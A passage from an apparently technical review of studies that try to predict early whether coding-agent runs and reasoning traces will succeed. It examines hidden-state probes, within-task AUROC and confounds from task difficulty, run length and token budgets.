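Published systems show the same pattern. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that halts a run once either a success classifier or a failure classifier reaches a high enough confidence, and reports that this saves 13% to 26% of agent steps at 89% to 97% accuracy. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran the released features on the SWE-rebench collection. Before the agent had acted, the pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72, but the within-task AUROC was 0.500. The within-task AUROC stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps and was still below 0.58 at the end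 of the run, when the pooled AUROC was 0.77.

EarlyEval is meant to make benchmarks cheaper to run, and recognising hard tasks helps to estimate an agent's overall success rate. But its accuracy doesn't reliably show how well it would help an operator decide which attempt to stop.

### Probes on the agent's hidden states

The predictors described so far used text and other visible features. A model's activations might contain signs of failure that those features miss, but most public collections of agent runs come from models whose activations are not available. One exception is *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026), in which two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified up to ten times.

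Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fed the recorded tokens back through these models and saved the hidden state at the last token the agent wrote in each of turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, at four layers spread across the network's depth. They trained a logistic regression on each set of hidden states to predict whether the run would fail, keeping all attempts at a task in the same fold.

The mean within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. After correction for the number of tests, no combination of layer and turn differed from chance for Laguna, and only one did for Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.551. A planted feature that encoded the outcome scored 1.000, while random noise and shuffled labels scored near chance, which shows that the method could detect a signal when one was present.

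The same hidden states predicted the length of the trajectory with an R² of up to 0.98 and the software repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00. Both can help a pooled probe predict failure. If the agent fails more often on one repository than on another, a probe that can identify the repository can use that difference to predict failure on new tasks, because the folds separate tasks but not repositories.

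To test how well length alone predicts failure, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a baseline from the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns. Every run has the same number of turns at a fixed checkpoint, so the baseline can distinguish runs only by the amount of text so far. Its pooled AUROC was higher at every checkpoint than that of the best probe, which had 2,048 inputs.

| Turns completed | Baseline's lead over the best probe in pooled AUROC |
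|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.093 |
| 5 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.029 |

The baseline scored 0.502 to 0.503 within tasks. The amount of text after one turn depends largely on the length of the prompt, which is the same for every attempt at a task, so the baseline can distinguish between tasks but can barely distinguish between attempts at the same task.

The within-task scores suggest that the probe could add little information beyond length at these early turns. They are better evidence about the run than the baseline's lead, which does not by itself prove that the probe adds nothing.

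Silva and colleagues trained probes on a different label, whether the code passes the tests at the current step. The probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 on tasks not used in training. As a control, they shuffled the labels, but this doesn't rule out that the probes detect task difficulty or the agent's progress. The original code always fails the tests, so a probe can do better than chance by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. They also found that probes could weakly predict the state of the code 50 steps ahead, with an AUROC of about 0.52 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.60 on a harder benchmark. They interpret this as a sign that the model anticipates its future program. Task difficulty could also produce this result, because it does not change from step to step.

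### Training on pairs from the same task

A predictor trained on pooled runs may miss a weak sign of trouble in a run because differences between tasks explain much more of the outcome. One remedy is to train it only to rank attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this with the visible record of the SWE-agent runs, but it helped only a little. The within-task AUROC was 0.526 after one turn, 0.535 after three and 0.547 after five.

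Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tried the idea with a more powerful predictor. They fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter language model on recent messages from each run up to its 20,000th token. Each training step used one successful and one failed attempt at the same task. On repositories held out from training, the mean within-task AUROC was 0.50 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.51). By the 20,000th token, agents had already run tests in 88% of the attempts still in progress and edited the code in 33%.

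These attempts came from the SWE-rebench collection that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had also used, and Wesley Assunção co-wrote both papers, so their findings are not fully independent. However, Srinivasan and colleagues found similar results with a simpler model in three further combinations of language model and agent software, where within-task scores at 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.48 to 0.51. All of these tests used the visible record, so they do not show whether training on same-task pairs would improve a probe on activations.

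### Checkpoints that reveal the ending

Some scores for early prediction are too high because of where the researchers cut the runs. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) represent an agent's behaviour as a network of states, one for each kind of action, and predict failure from what happens in each state. They report an AUROC of 0.799 on complete SWE-agent runs. To test early prediction, they cut each run at a fraction of its final length, such as 25% or 50%.

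Cutting each run at 25% of its turns reveals its total length to the predictor. Ten visible turns imply a total of 40, and 25 imply a total of 100. A monitor watching a live run doesn't have this information.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the system and obtained an AUROC of 0.806 on complete runs. They then compared different kinds of checkpoint. The AUROC was 0.630 at 25% of the final length, 0.566 at a fixed turn that showed a similar amount of the run, and 0.571 at a fixed number of tokens. The final length alone scored 0.614, so much of the apparent early warning at the 25% checkpoint came from its position, which depends on the final length.

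Run length predicts failure mainly because hard tasks both lengthen runs and cause more failures. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. Because those agents differ in ability, the second result does not show that a given agent improves its chances by working longer.

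### Later turns and weaker models

Fixed checkpoints avoid the leak but exclude runs that end early. The table shows SWE-agent results for predictors that use the visible record. A mixed unit is a model-task pair with at least one failure and one success.

| Turns seen | Runs left | Mixed units left | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 926 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 920 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
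| 10 | 63,657 | 885 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 620 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Matching on the task does not remove this kind of selection, because once an agent's quick failures on a task drop out, the remaining failures may be easier or harder to distinguish from its successes. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ruled this out for the first ten turns by scoring the same 63,657 runs, all of which lasted at least ten turns, at every checkpoint. The within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the signal does grow over those turns. The further rise to 0.653 may partly reflect selection, since 44% of those runs had ended by turn 20.

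On SWE-rebench, the within-task AUROC did not grow, staying between 0.494 and 0.501 from the second turn to the twentieth. Using the same features in both collections changed the SWE-agent results by at most 0.035, so the choice of features does not explain the difference between the collections.

The strength of the model might explain the difference between SWE-agent and SWE-rebench. The SWE-agent runs came from Llama 3 models and the SWE-rebench runs from the much stronger Qwen3-Coder. Within SWE-agent, the score at ten turns was 0.636 for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.569 for the one with 405 billion. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, stronger models tended to have lower within-task scores, with a rank correlation of −0.66. The weakest model had a score of 0.832 and the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490.

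Each model's score is noisy because LiveClawBench has only 1,000 same-task pairs across all models. If the pairs were split evenly among the models, chance alone would move each score by about 0.08 in either direction. The two strongest models' scores are therefore consistent with 0.5, while 0.832 is well outside the range expected from chance.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat the link with model strength as only an association, because the models also differ in other ways. The link may exist because weaker models make more visible mistakes. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe a Django task on which GPT-4 made 28 syntax errors in 36 actions. Claude 4 Sonnet, using the same agent software, made none in 37 actions and solved the task.

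### How accurate a monitor would need to be

To test how useful such scores are in practice, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each step, a policy chooses a task and draws one of its recorded attempts at random. It subtracts the tokens that the attempt used from the budget and, if the attempt succeeded, removes the task from the list. The policy aims to solve as many tasks as possible before the budget runs out.

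Information about task difficulty helped a lot. With a budget of 2 million tokens on the Qwen runs, a policy that started from the other model's success rates solved 162 tasks on average, compared with 53 for rotating through the tasks and 173 for a policy given the true success rates. Every policy except the rotation was also given each task's average token use from the recorded runs, so a new deployment would probably gain less.

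Stopping runs early did not help. With a monitor added after five turns, the policy solved between 0.6 and 4.2 fewer tasks on average on the Laguna runs, depending on the budget, though none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero.

In simulations where the monitor's accuracy could be set to any level, early stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The real early monitors had reached 0.50 to 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor brought no benefit at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens, probably because a policy with a small budget already uses it on tasks that the agent usually solves, which leaves few failures to cut short. The thresholds depend on the benchmark and the budget, so they are not a general standard for monitors.

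The benefit of restarting a stopped run on the same task depends even more on information about the attempt. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that restarting from scratch after an alarm raised the share of solved tasks only from 66.6% to 66.8%. The share was 71.8% when the new attempt could build on the old one's edits.

Srinivasan and colleagues explain how a monitor can look useful in such experiments without detecting bad attempts. In one of their settings, restarts chosen by a predictor solved about 2.0 percentage points more tasks than the same number of random restarts. They split this gain much like the pooled AUROC, with about 1.75 points coming from choosing which tasks to restart and 0.24 from choosing among attempts at the same task. Letting every run continue would have solved 28.7% of tasks instead of 20.7%.

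### How small a signal the data could reveal

A within-task AUROC uses only tasks with both outcomes, which in the original collection were 203 of the 500 tasks for Laguna and 174 for Qwen. The result therefore does not cover tasks that the agent always fails, where most of the wasted tokens may be. Which tasks are mixed also depends on the number of attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability q, then r attempts produce both outcomes with probability

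1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r

For q = 0.9, this is 27% with three attempts and 65% with ten. Tasks with evenly split outcomes also get more weight in the average, because five failures and five successes make 25 pairs, while one failure and nine successes make nine.

Because of memory limits, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also excluded runs longer than 16,000 tokens, which reduced the mixed tasks for Laguna from 203 to 142. They excluded these runs instead of shortening them so that the visible part would not depend on the final length. The probe results may not carry over to longer runs.

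With 142 mixed tasks, the standard error of the within-task AUROC was 0.0193. For an 80% chance of detecting a signal at the usual 5% significance level, the true AUROC has to be about 2.8 standard errors above 0.5:

0.5 + 2.8 × 0.0193 = 0.554

The study could easily have missed a true value of 0.53. Halving the smallest detectable signal would take about four times as many mixed tasks, or about 2,000 tasks in total if the same share were mixed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore call the early signal weak rather than absent.

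Srinivasan and colleagues set a tighter limit for visible features. Across 38,447 same-task pairs, a model based on counts of the agent's actions had a 90% interval from 0.49 to 0.51. This is evidence that the counts contain almost no information about the attempt at 20,000 tokens, rather than just a failure to detect any.

A probe may also score near 0.5 because the outcome is not yet settled, in which case a better probe would not help. In a pilot with repeated runs of two Llama models, Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to the task and 42% to differences between runs of the same model on the same task. Some of that 42% depends on tokens the model has not yet sampled at an early checkpoint, so no probe at that checkpoint could predict it.

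### Task, model and state

Matching runs by task does not remove all confounding if the runs come from different models. Shi and Assunção studied seven models that had each attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified once, so two runs of the same task always came from different models. Within tasks, a score based only on which model was running had an AUROC of 0.72. Predictors given the run but not the model's identity reached only 0.60 to 0.61. When comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task, they ranked the two correctly 68% to 69% of the time if the generally weaker model had failed, but only 42% of the time if the stronger one had. This would be expected if the predictors were partly identifying the model from its behaviour.

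Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoid this by holding both the model and the task constant, but runs can still be in different states when the prediction is made. Although all attempts at a task begin with the same prompt, by turn ten one may have reproduced the bug while another is still searching for the right file.

Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times and has reproduced the bug by turn ten in five of those attempts. Four of these five succeed, but only one of the other five does. Pairing each successful attempt with each failed one gives 25 pairs. A probe that detects only whether the agent has reproduced the bug ranks 16 pairs correctly, ties on eight and gets one wrong. With ties counted as half, its within-task AUROC is 20/25 = 0.80, although anyone could read the same fact in the log.

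A high within-task score therefore rules out task difficulty as an explanation, but not the visible state of the run. For example, the rise to 0.598 on SWE-agent came from predictors that used only the visible record. The near-chance scores of the early probes are easier to interpret, because those probes could use differences in state between attempts as well as anything else in the activations, and still barely separated failures from successes.

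If a probe scores well within tasks, the next step is to compare it with a baseline that has the visible record of the same runs, or to match the runs on their state too. Matching quickly reduces the number of usable pairs. In the example, only eight of the 25 pairs would remain if both runs had to match on whether the agent has reproduced the bug.

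## Predicting whether a reasoning trace will succeed under a token budget

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a trace, before it answers, and operators usually limit how many tokens it may use. The visible state is simpler than a coding agent's, mainly the text so far and the number of tokens left. Bulut studied two claims about these traces: that they contain breakthroughs, moments when the reasoning suddenly makes a problem solvable, and that a probe can predict from the first few tokens whether the answer will be right. The token budget can make a breakthrough seem to occur, and the problem's difficulty can make a probe seem to predict the outcome early.

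### How a budget can look like a breakthrough

To find a breakthrough, researchers cut a finished trace after t tokens, let the model continue from there several times, and record how often it reaches the right answer (the solve rate). They repeat this at later cuts. A jump in the solve rate between two cuts does not by itself show that the model had an important idea there.

But each continuation also has a limited budget. Suppose a model always needs about 2,500 tokens for a certain problem, all of it routine calculation, and each continuation may use 1,024. Before token 1,476, the remaining work doesn't fit, so every continuation fails. After that it fits, and the solve rate jumps from 0 to 1 even though the model is still doing the same routine calculation. A fresh attempt with 2,500 tokens would have succeeded too.

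Bulut encountered this problem with Ministral-3 3B, a small open reasoning model. Its traces seemed to contain clear breakthroughs when continuations were limited to 1,024 tokens. When the limit was 4,096 tokens, the model could solve the same problems continuing from only the first 16 tokens of a trace.

### The restart control

Bulut's remedy is to compare each continuation with a fresh attempt that has the same total number of tokens. Let p(t; B) be the solve rate of continuations that start at token t and may use B more tokens, and R(C) the solve rate of fresh attempts with C tokens. The advantage of keeping the prefix, the part of the trace before the cut, is

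adv(t) = p(t; B) − R(t + B)

The budget-fit time is the earliest cut at which p(t; B) is at least 0.75 and remains so at the next cut. The prefix-value time is the earliest such cut at which the advantage is also at least 0.5.

Take a cut at token 896 with B = 1,024, and suppose all four continuations succeed. A fair fresh attempt gets 896 + 1,024 = 1,920 tokens. Bulut measured fresh attempts only at 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and interpolated between these on a logarithmic scale, where 1,920 lies about 91% of the way from 1,024 to 2,048. If fresh attempts succeed 25% of the time with 1,024 tokens and 75% with 2,048, then

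R(1,920) ≈ 0.25 + 0.91 × 0.50 ≈ 0.70

The advantage is only about 0.30, so token 896 could be the budget-fit time but not the prefix-value time. If fresh attempts succeed 25% of the time at both budgets, the advantage is 0.75 and the cut meets both conditions.

### One problem in 178

Bulut applied this test to two small open models, Ministral-3 and Gemma-4 E4B, on 89 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Each of the 178 problem-model pairs, or cells, had one original trace of up to 16,384 tokens. Bulut cut each trace at points from token 16 to token 8,192 and generated at least four continuations from each cut.

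| Result | Ministral-3 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable from the first 16 tokens | 17 | 26 |
| Solvable by a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens | 33 | 4 |
| Limited by the prefix | 0 | 1 |
| Solve rate rises, but without a large enough advantage | 2 | 3 |
| Solve rate rises only at the last cut | 8 | 0 |
| Unsolved | 29 | 55 |

Only one cell was limited by its prefix, with a prefix-value time of 896 tokens and an advantage of 0.75. Two more cells passed the 0.5 margin, but they belong in the second row under Bulut's rules because a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens was enough. With a margin of 0.25, seven cells would have passed instead of three.

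The 1 in 178 figure makes genuine breakthroughs look somewhat rarer than the evidence supports. The model could solve the problem almost immediately in 43 cells and never solved it in 84, so at most 51 cells could have shown an apparent breakthrough partway through. Each solve rate is also based on few continuations. If the true solve rate is 0.5, at least three of four continuations will succeed 31% of the time. Bulut therefore ran more continuations for many ambiguous cells, and says that the single positive case needs replication.

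The fresh attempts also showed that the two models failed for different reasons. On the 49 problems that Bulut added last, excluding those solvable immediately, Ministral-3 solved none from scratch with 1,024 tokens, 19% with 2,048, 45% with 4,096 and 79% with 8,192. Gemma-4 stayed at 10% to 12% across these budgets. The budget therefore largely determines whether Ministral-3 solves these problems, but it has little effect on Gemma-4.

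### Whether to continue or restart

A prefix can be useful without passing the 0.5 margin. Bulut examined 13 Ministral-3 traces whose solve rate first became high at the last cut. For nine of them, the matching budget for a fresh attempt was within the measured range, and continuing did better than restarting in all nine, with a median advantage of 0.31. The matching budget for the other four was 9,216 tokens, which Bulut had not run. Compared with fresh attempts at 8,192 tokens, continuing did better in two of the four and tied in the other two.

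For most of these problems, the prefix saved tokens but was not needed to solve them. In 11 of the 13 cases, fresh attempts with the largest measured budget also reached a solve rate of 0.75. Bulut chose these traces for their high solve rate at the last cut, so the nine wins do not show that continuing is usually better.

An operator deciding whether to continue or restart a live run faces a different comparison, because the tokens already used can't be recovered. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) therefore compares the two options under the same remaining budget. In the example above, a fresh attempt would now get 1,024 tokens instead of 1,920. This usually makes continuing look better. Srinivasan and colleagues found that continuing was at least as good as restarting on both solve rate and cost, and better on one of them, in 216 of 224 simulated settings for coding agents.

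Restarting can still be better when a trace has gone wrong. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) sampled 16 continuations from each of ten points in failed mathematics traces. In the examples shown, the solve rate was high for continuations from early points but fell sharply for those from later points.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured similar declines in failed runs of coding agents, giving each continuation only the steps left from the original budget of 100. They identified 30 runs in which restarting at a certain point looked better than continuing. Of 240 actual restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. Finding those points took about 331 continuations per run, so monitoring an agent this way would take a lot of compute.

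A shrinking budget can also make a run appear to collapse. Shen and colleagues repeated the measurement on ten runs, giving the agent the full 100 steps from every point. In four runs, the largest drop in solve rate moved by more than three steps. For a weaker agent, it moved later in all ten. Part of the apparent collapse therefore came from having fewer steps left.

Larger reasoning models differ in whether they do better by continuing an unfinished attempt or restarting. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) tested four of them on 57 olympiad problems, comparing continuing for another 200,000 tokens with starting a new attempt of that length. Always restarting was better for Muse Spark 1.2 and GPT-5.5, while always continuing was better for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. The difference was large only for Muse, where always continuing produced an average of 9.74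 fewer solutions per 171 attempts than the best choice on each problem, and always restarting produced 0.57 fewer.

The difference may be partly due to how many tokens each model needs to turn an idea into a finished proof. When Hasan and colleagues gave the models a short sketch of a proof, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 attempts within 200,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 within that limit and 153 with eight times as many tokens. Starting again does more harm to a model that often has the right idea but needs more tokens to finish the proof.

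### A baseline that knows only the question

Bulut's second experiment tested whether the start of a trace helps predict success once the question is known. The **question-only baseline** was a logistic regression on features that don't depend on the attempt: the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five simple measures of its text, such as the number of equation symbols, and which of the two models was attempting it.

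A second regression had the same inputs plus fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens. These described how uncertain the model was about each next token, how its predictions changed from token to token, and how its hidden states changed. Bulut fixed the analysis in advance and used the 17 test problems only once. The primary outcome was whether the original trace, with its budget of 16,384 tokens, reached the right answer.

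The baseline had an AUROC of 0.83, and adding the early signals raised it to 0.85. The difference was 0.026, with a 95% interval from −0.054 to 0.167, so Bulut detected no gain. On a second outcome, whether fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens usually succeeded, the added signals lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.78, but the interval for this difference also included zero.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, shows that the measured gain from probing hidden states depends on the baseline. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs all of its layers four times for each token. Kirin probed it during the first 48 tokens of its reasoning about logic questions, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.153 over a baseline that used only the model's confidence in its tokens. When the baseline also included six facts about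 the question, such as the length of the required proof, the gain was 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Kirin also changed how the probe combined its inputs, so the question facts may not explain the whole reduction.

### What the null result excludes

Bulut's result leaves open whether early signals are useful. The baseline's AUROC was 0.828 before rounding, so the largest possible gain was 0.172. The interval extends to 0.167, so it excludes only gains between 0.167 and 0.172. A useful gain of 0.10 is compatible with the data.

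The test was imprecise because it had only 33 cells. As a further check, Bulut removed the official difficulty level from both regressions. The baseline then had less information, but its AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.914. This suggests that small differences between scores on this test set mean little.

For Gemma-4, the baseline ranked all 16 test cases perfectly, so no early signal could have improved on it. For Ministral-3, it scored 0.69 on 17 cases, and the early signals raised this to 0.76. Any benefit for Ministral-3 would be hard to see in the combined result.

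The null result also applies only to the fifteen summaries, so a probe on the full hidden state might find something they miss. Because each cell had only one original trace, the test could not compare successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same problem.

To show that an effect is negligible, researchers have to say how small it must be. Srinivasan and colleagues could call their action-count result equivalent to chance because its whole 90% interval lay within the range they had chosen, 0.47 to 0.53. Bulut set no such range in advance, and Bulut's interval would have been too wide to fit within any reasonable one.

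### The claim about four tokens

The best-known result that Bulut re-examined comes from David (2025), *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*. David gave Qwen3-8B 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest, and saved one trace of up to 512 tokens for each. A linear probe on the hidden states of the first four reasoning tokens predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether the answer would be correct, and the AUROC stayed around 0.8 past the 100th token. David concluded that the model assesses its own chance of success within a few tokens.

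David compared the probe with a baseline that used the model's uncertainty about the next token and the length of the trace so far. The baseline's best AUROC was 0.59, at eight tokens, where the probe's was more than 0.21 higher. At 32 tokens the gap was 0.39. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information beyond next-token uncertainty. However, trace length could add little to the baseline, because all traces cut at the same token have the same length.

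Neither input describes the difficulty of the problem. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so about 73% of its successes and 18% of its failures were on easy problems. A predictor that knows only whether a problem is easy or hard therefore has an AUROC of

0.5 + (0.73 − 0.18) / 2 ≈ 0.77

This is much closer to the probe's 0.84 than the 0.59 of David's baseline.

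David examined easy and hard problems separately, which is a partial matched control. At four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, so it was detecting more than whether a problem was easy or hard. But each group contains two official levels and many topics, and problems of the same level can differ in difficulty.

The token limit may also have affected the labels. Of the 1,500 traces, 566 reached the 512-token limit, and about 620 had wrong answers. If David counted traces that ran out of tokens as wrong, many of the failures may be solutions that did not fit within the limit. The probe would then partly be predicting how long a solution each problem needs.

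Kirin found a large effect of this kind on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a limit of 224 new tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers the scoring program could read were correct.

### Reconstructing the result with repeated attempts

David's data contain only one attempt per problem, so they can't be used to compare attempts at the same problem. Bulut therefore applied a similar probe to a public collection in which another reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had attempted each of 128 MATH problems 256 times. Bulut ran the recorded tokens through a compressed version of that model to obtain the hidden states.

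With eight attempts per problem, the probe's pooled AUROC at four tokens was 0.849, almost the same as David's 0.84. Bulut then tested the probe on all 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems with a suitable mix of successes and failures. The within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested up to token 512.

This is stronger evidence than the null result on 17 problems, because the interval is narrow and the test holds the problem constant. The average gives more weight to problems with many failures, but weighting by pairs of attempts gave a similar result of 0.515 (interval 0.481 to 0.562).

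The reconstruction does not fully explain David's findings. The two studies used different models and token limits, and their pooled scores agree only at the start. In Bulut's data, the pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by token 16 and stayed around 0.55 to 0.58 from token 32, while David's probe was still near its best at token 32. Bulut suggests that the early hidden states carry information from the prompt that fades as the model writes. Something else, possibly the 512-token limit, must explain David's higher scores at later tokens.

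### A difficulty score that never reads the trace

Bulut also measured how well difficulty alone predicts success in a much larger collection, 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. Bulut scored each answer by the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that succeeded. This score used neither the text of the problem nor the trace, yet its AUROC was 0.873.

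For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt, so the score was whether that attempt had succeeded. If every problem were like this, an AUROC of 0.873 would mean that the other attempt succeeded about 75 percentage points more often when the answer being predicted was right than when it was wrong. So for most problems in the collection, the model either usually succeeded or usually failed.

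The probe studies that Bulut cites report AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95. The score of 0.873 shows that a result in this range is possible without any information about the attempt. It doesn't prove that those probes rely on difficulty, since their tasks and models differ.

### Training a probe to compare attempts

Bulut later trained a new probe only on the differences between attempts at the same problem, subtracting the problem's average hidden state from each attempt's hidden state. On other problems, this probe's mean within-problem AUROC was 0.490 at four tokens, rose to 0.556 at 32 tokens (interval 0.522 to 0.588), and was between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. So a small signal carries over between problems, but it appears only after the first few tokens.

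Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. At four tokens, most were near chance, but three had AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. When Bulut shuffled the labels within problems, the best of the 22 probes scored as high as 0.76, so 0.78 is only slightly better than chance could produce. The three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

On the two problems with the highest scores, successful attempts were four to six times as long as failed ones. The model apparently sometimes answered with little reasoning, and its first tokens already showed this. On the third problem, failures and successes had similar lengths, so if the signal is real, the probe must have detected some other difference.

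Kirin found a stronger within-question signal on logic questions. In 73 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time, with an interval from 64% to 83%. But in a larger set of 237 pairs, it ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the wrong answer came earlier in its trace than the correct answer did in its own, and only 52% otherwise. The probe seems to have detected mainly that the model was about to answer too soon. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did about as well.

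## Locating the failing step in a reasoning trace: the probe against trace length

Trace length is also a confound when a probe has to find the step at which a trace went wrong. Such steps usually come late, so a predictor given only the trace's length can do well, and a probe can recover information about length from the activations.

### Remaining length in the activations

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict how many tokens a model had left to write. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven datasets, two of which ask the model to count up or down.

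One probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and predicts the total length of the answer in tokens. Subtracting one for each token generated gives a forecast of the remaining length at every later position without using later hidden states. A second probe reads the hidden state at every position and predicts the remaining length from it. If the second probe is more accurate than the countdown, the later hidden states contain information that the first forecast lacked.

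The table gives the average error in tokens for Llama-3.1-8B on six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Always predicting the median | Countdown from the prompt | Probe at every position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
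| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| Counting up | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |

The second probe beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. It beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 combinations, came within a token of it in two and did worse in five. The countdown is given the exact position, while the probe has to infer it, so the later states may still add information in those five combinations.

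In most cases, the later hidden states allow a better forecast than the prompt alone. This does not show that the model keeps a running estimate of how much text is left, because the text written so far also contains clues, such as a nearly finished calculation. Merzouk and colleagues did not compare the second probe with a predictor that reads that text. In another model, Qwen3-4B, the probe's forecast rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait" and fell by an average of 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. The probe may just have learned that long passages follow "Wait".

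Merzouk and colleagues also excluded answers that reached the 1,024-token limit, because their full length is unknown. The results therefore don't show whether a probe could predict that an answer will reach the limit. The excluded answers made up 31% of Llama's test answers on OpenThoughts.

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained a linear probe to predict which tenth of a reasoning trace a token came from. For Qwen3-4B, the probe was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On traces longer than 16,000 tokens, its accuracy was 21.2%. A probe meant to find a failing step could use a token's position in the trace instead of anything about the failure.

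### What counts as the failing step

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 35,854 hard math problems, with four traces for nearly every problem. They divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. After about 60% of the steps, they had the model continue the trace 4 to 16 times and recorded how often it solved the problem.

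The failing step is the first one after which the solve rate never again exceeds 0.1. If V(t) is the solve rate after step t, then

V*(t) = the highest V at step t or later

failing step = the first t with V*(t) ≤ 0.1

Here is an invented example.

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate V | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Best from here on, V* | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

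The failing step is step 8. A simpler definition, the first step with the lowest solve rate, would give step 4, even though the model could still solve the problem from step 6. On the real traces, the two definitions agreed in only 15% of cases for the smaller model and 12.5% for the larger.

Not every wrong trace has such a step. In more than half, V* is already at or below 0.1 before the reasoning starts, which Subhnil and colleagues call a capability gap. In a near miss, V* stays above 0.1 to the end, but the trace still gives a wrong answer. The remaining traces, just under 40%, derail, meaning they become unrecoverable partway through. Subhnil and colleagues call these PITs.

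The labels are noisy. Of 815 traces labeled as derailed based on one set of continuations, 84 fell into a different category based on a second set. Each continuation was limited to 4,096 tokens, so some may have failed only because the solution did not fit, as in Bulut's experiments.

### The length rule

The baseline predicts the failing step from the number of steps in the trace, L, and one fitted constant, f:

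predicted step = f × (L − 1), rounded

With f = 0.75, the rule predicts step 15 in a trace of 21 steps. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the labelled failing step, so this one is a hit if the labelled step is anywhere from 13 to 17. The rule works because failing steps cluster late in the trace, with a median position about three quarters of the way through.

The hit rate also depends on trace length, since a guess of step 3 in a five-step trace cannot miss. Subhnil and colleagues therefore fitted f separately for each comparison, using other problems. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) shows why this matters on a related task. Output length predicted correct answers on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models, but the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 on a benchmark not used for fitting.

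### The probes against the rule

Subhnil and colleagues tested three probes on the smaller model. They trained the value probe to predict the solve rate at each step, then applied the definition of the failing step to its predictions. They trained the final-label probe only on whether a trace ended in the right answer, and took the step where its prediction dropped most as the failing step. They trained the pointer probe to predict the position of the failing step directly.

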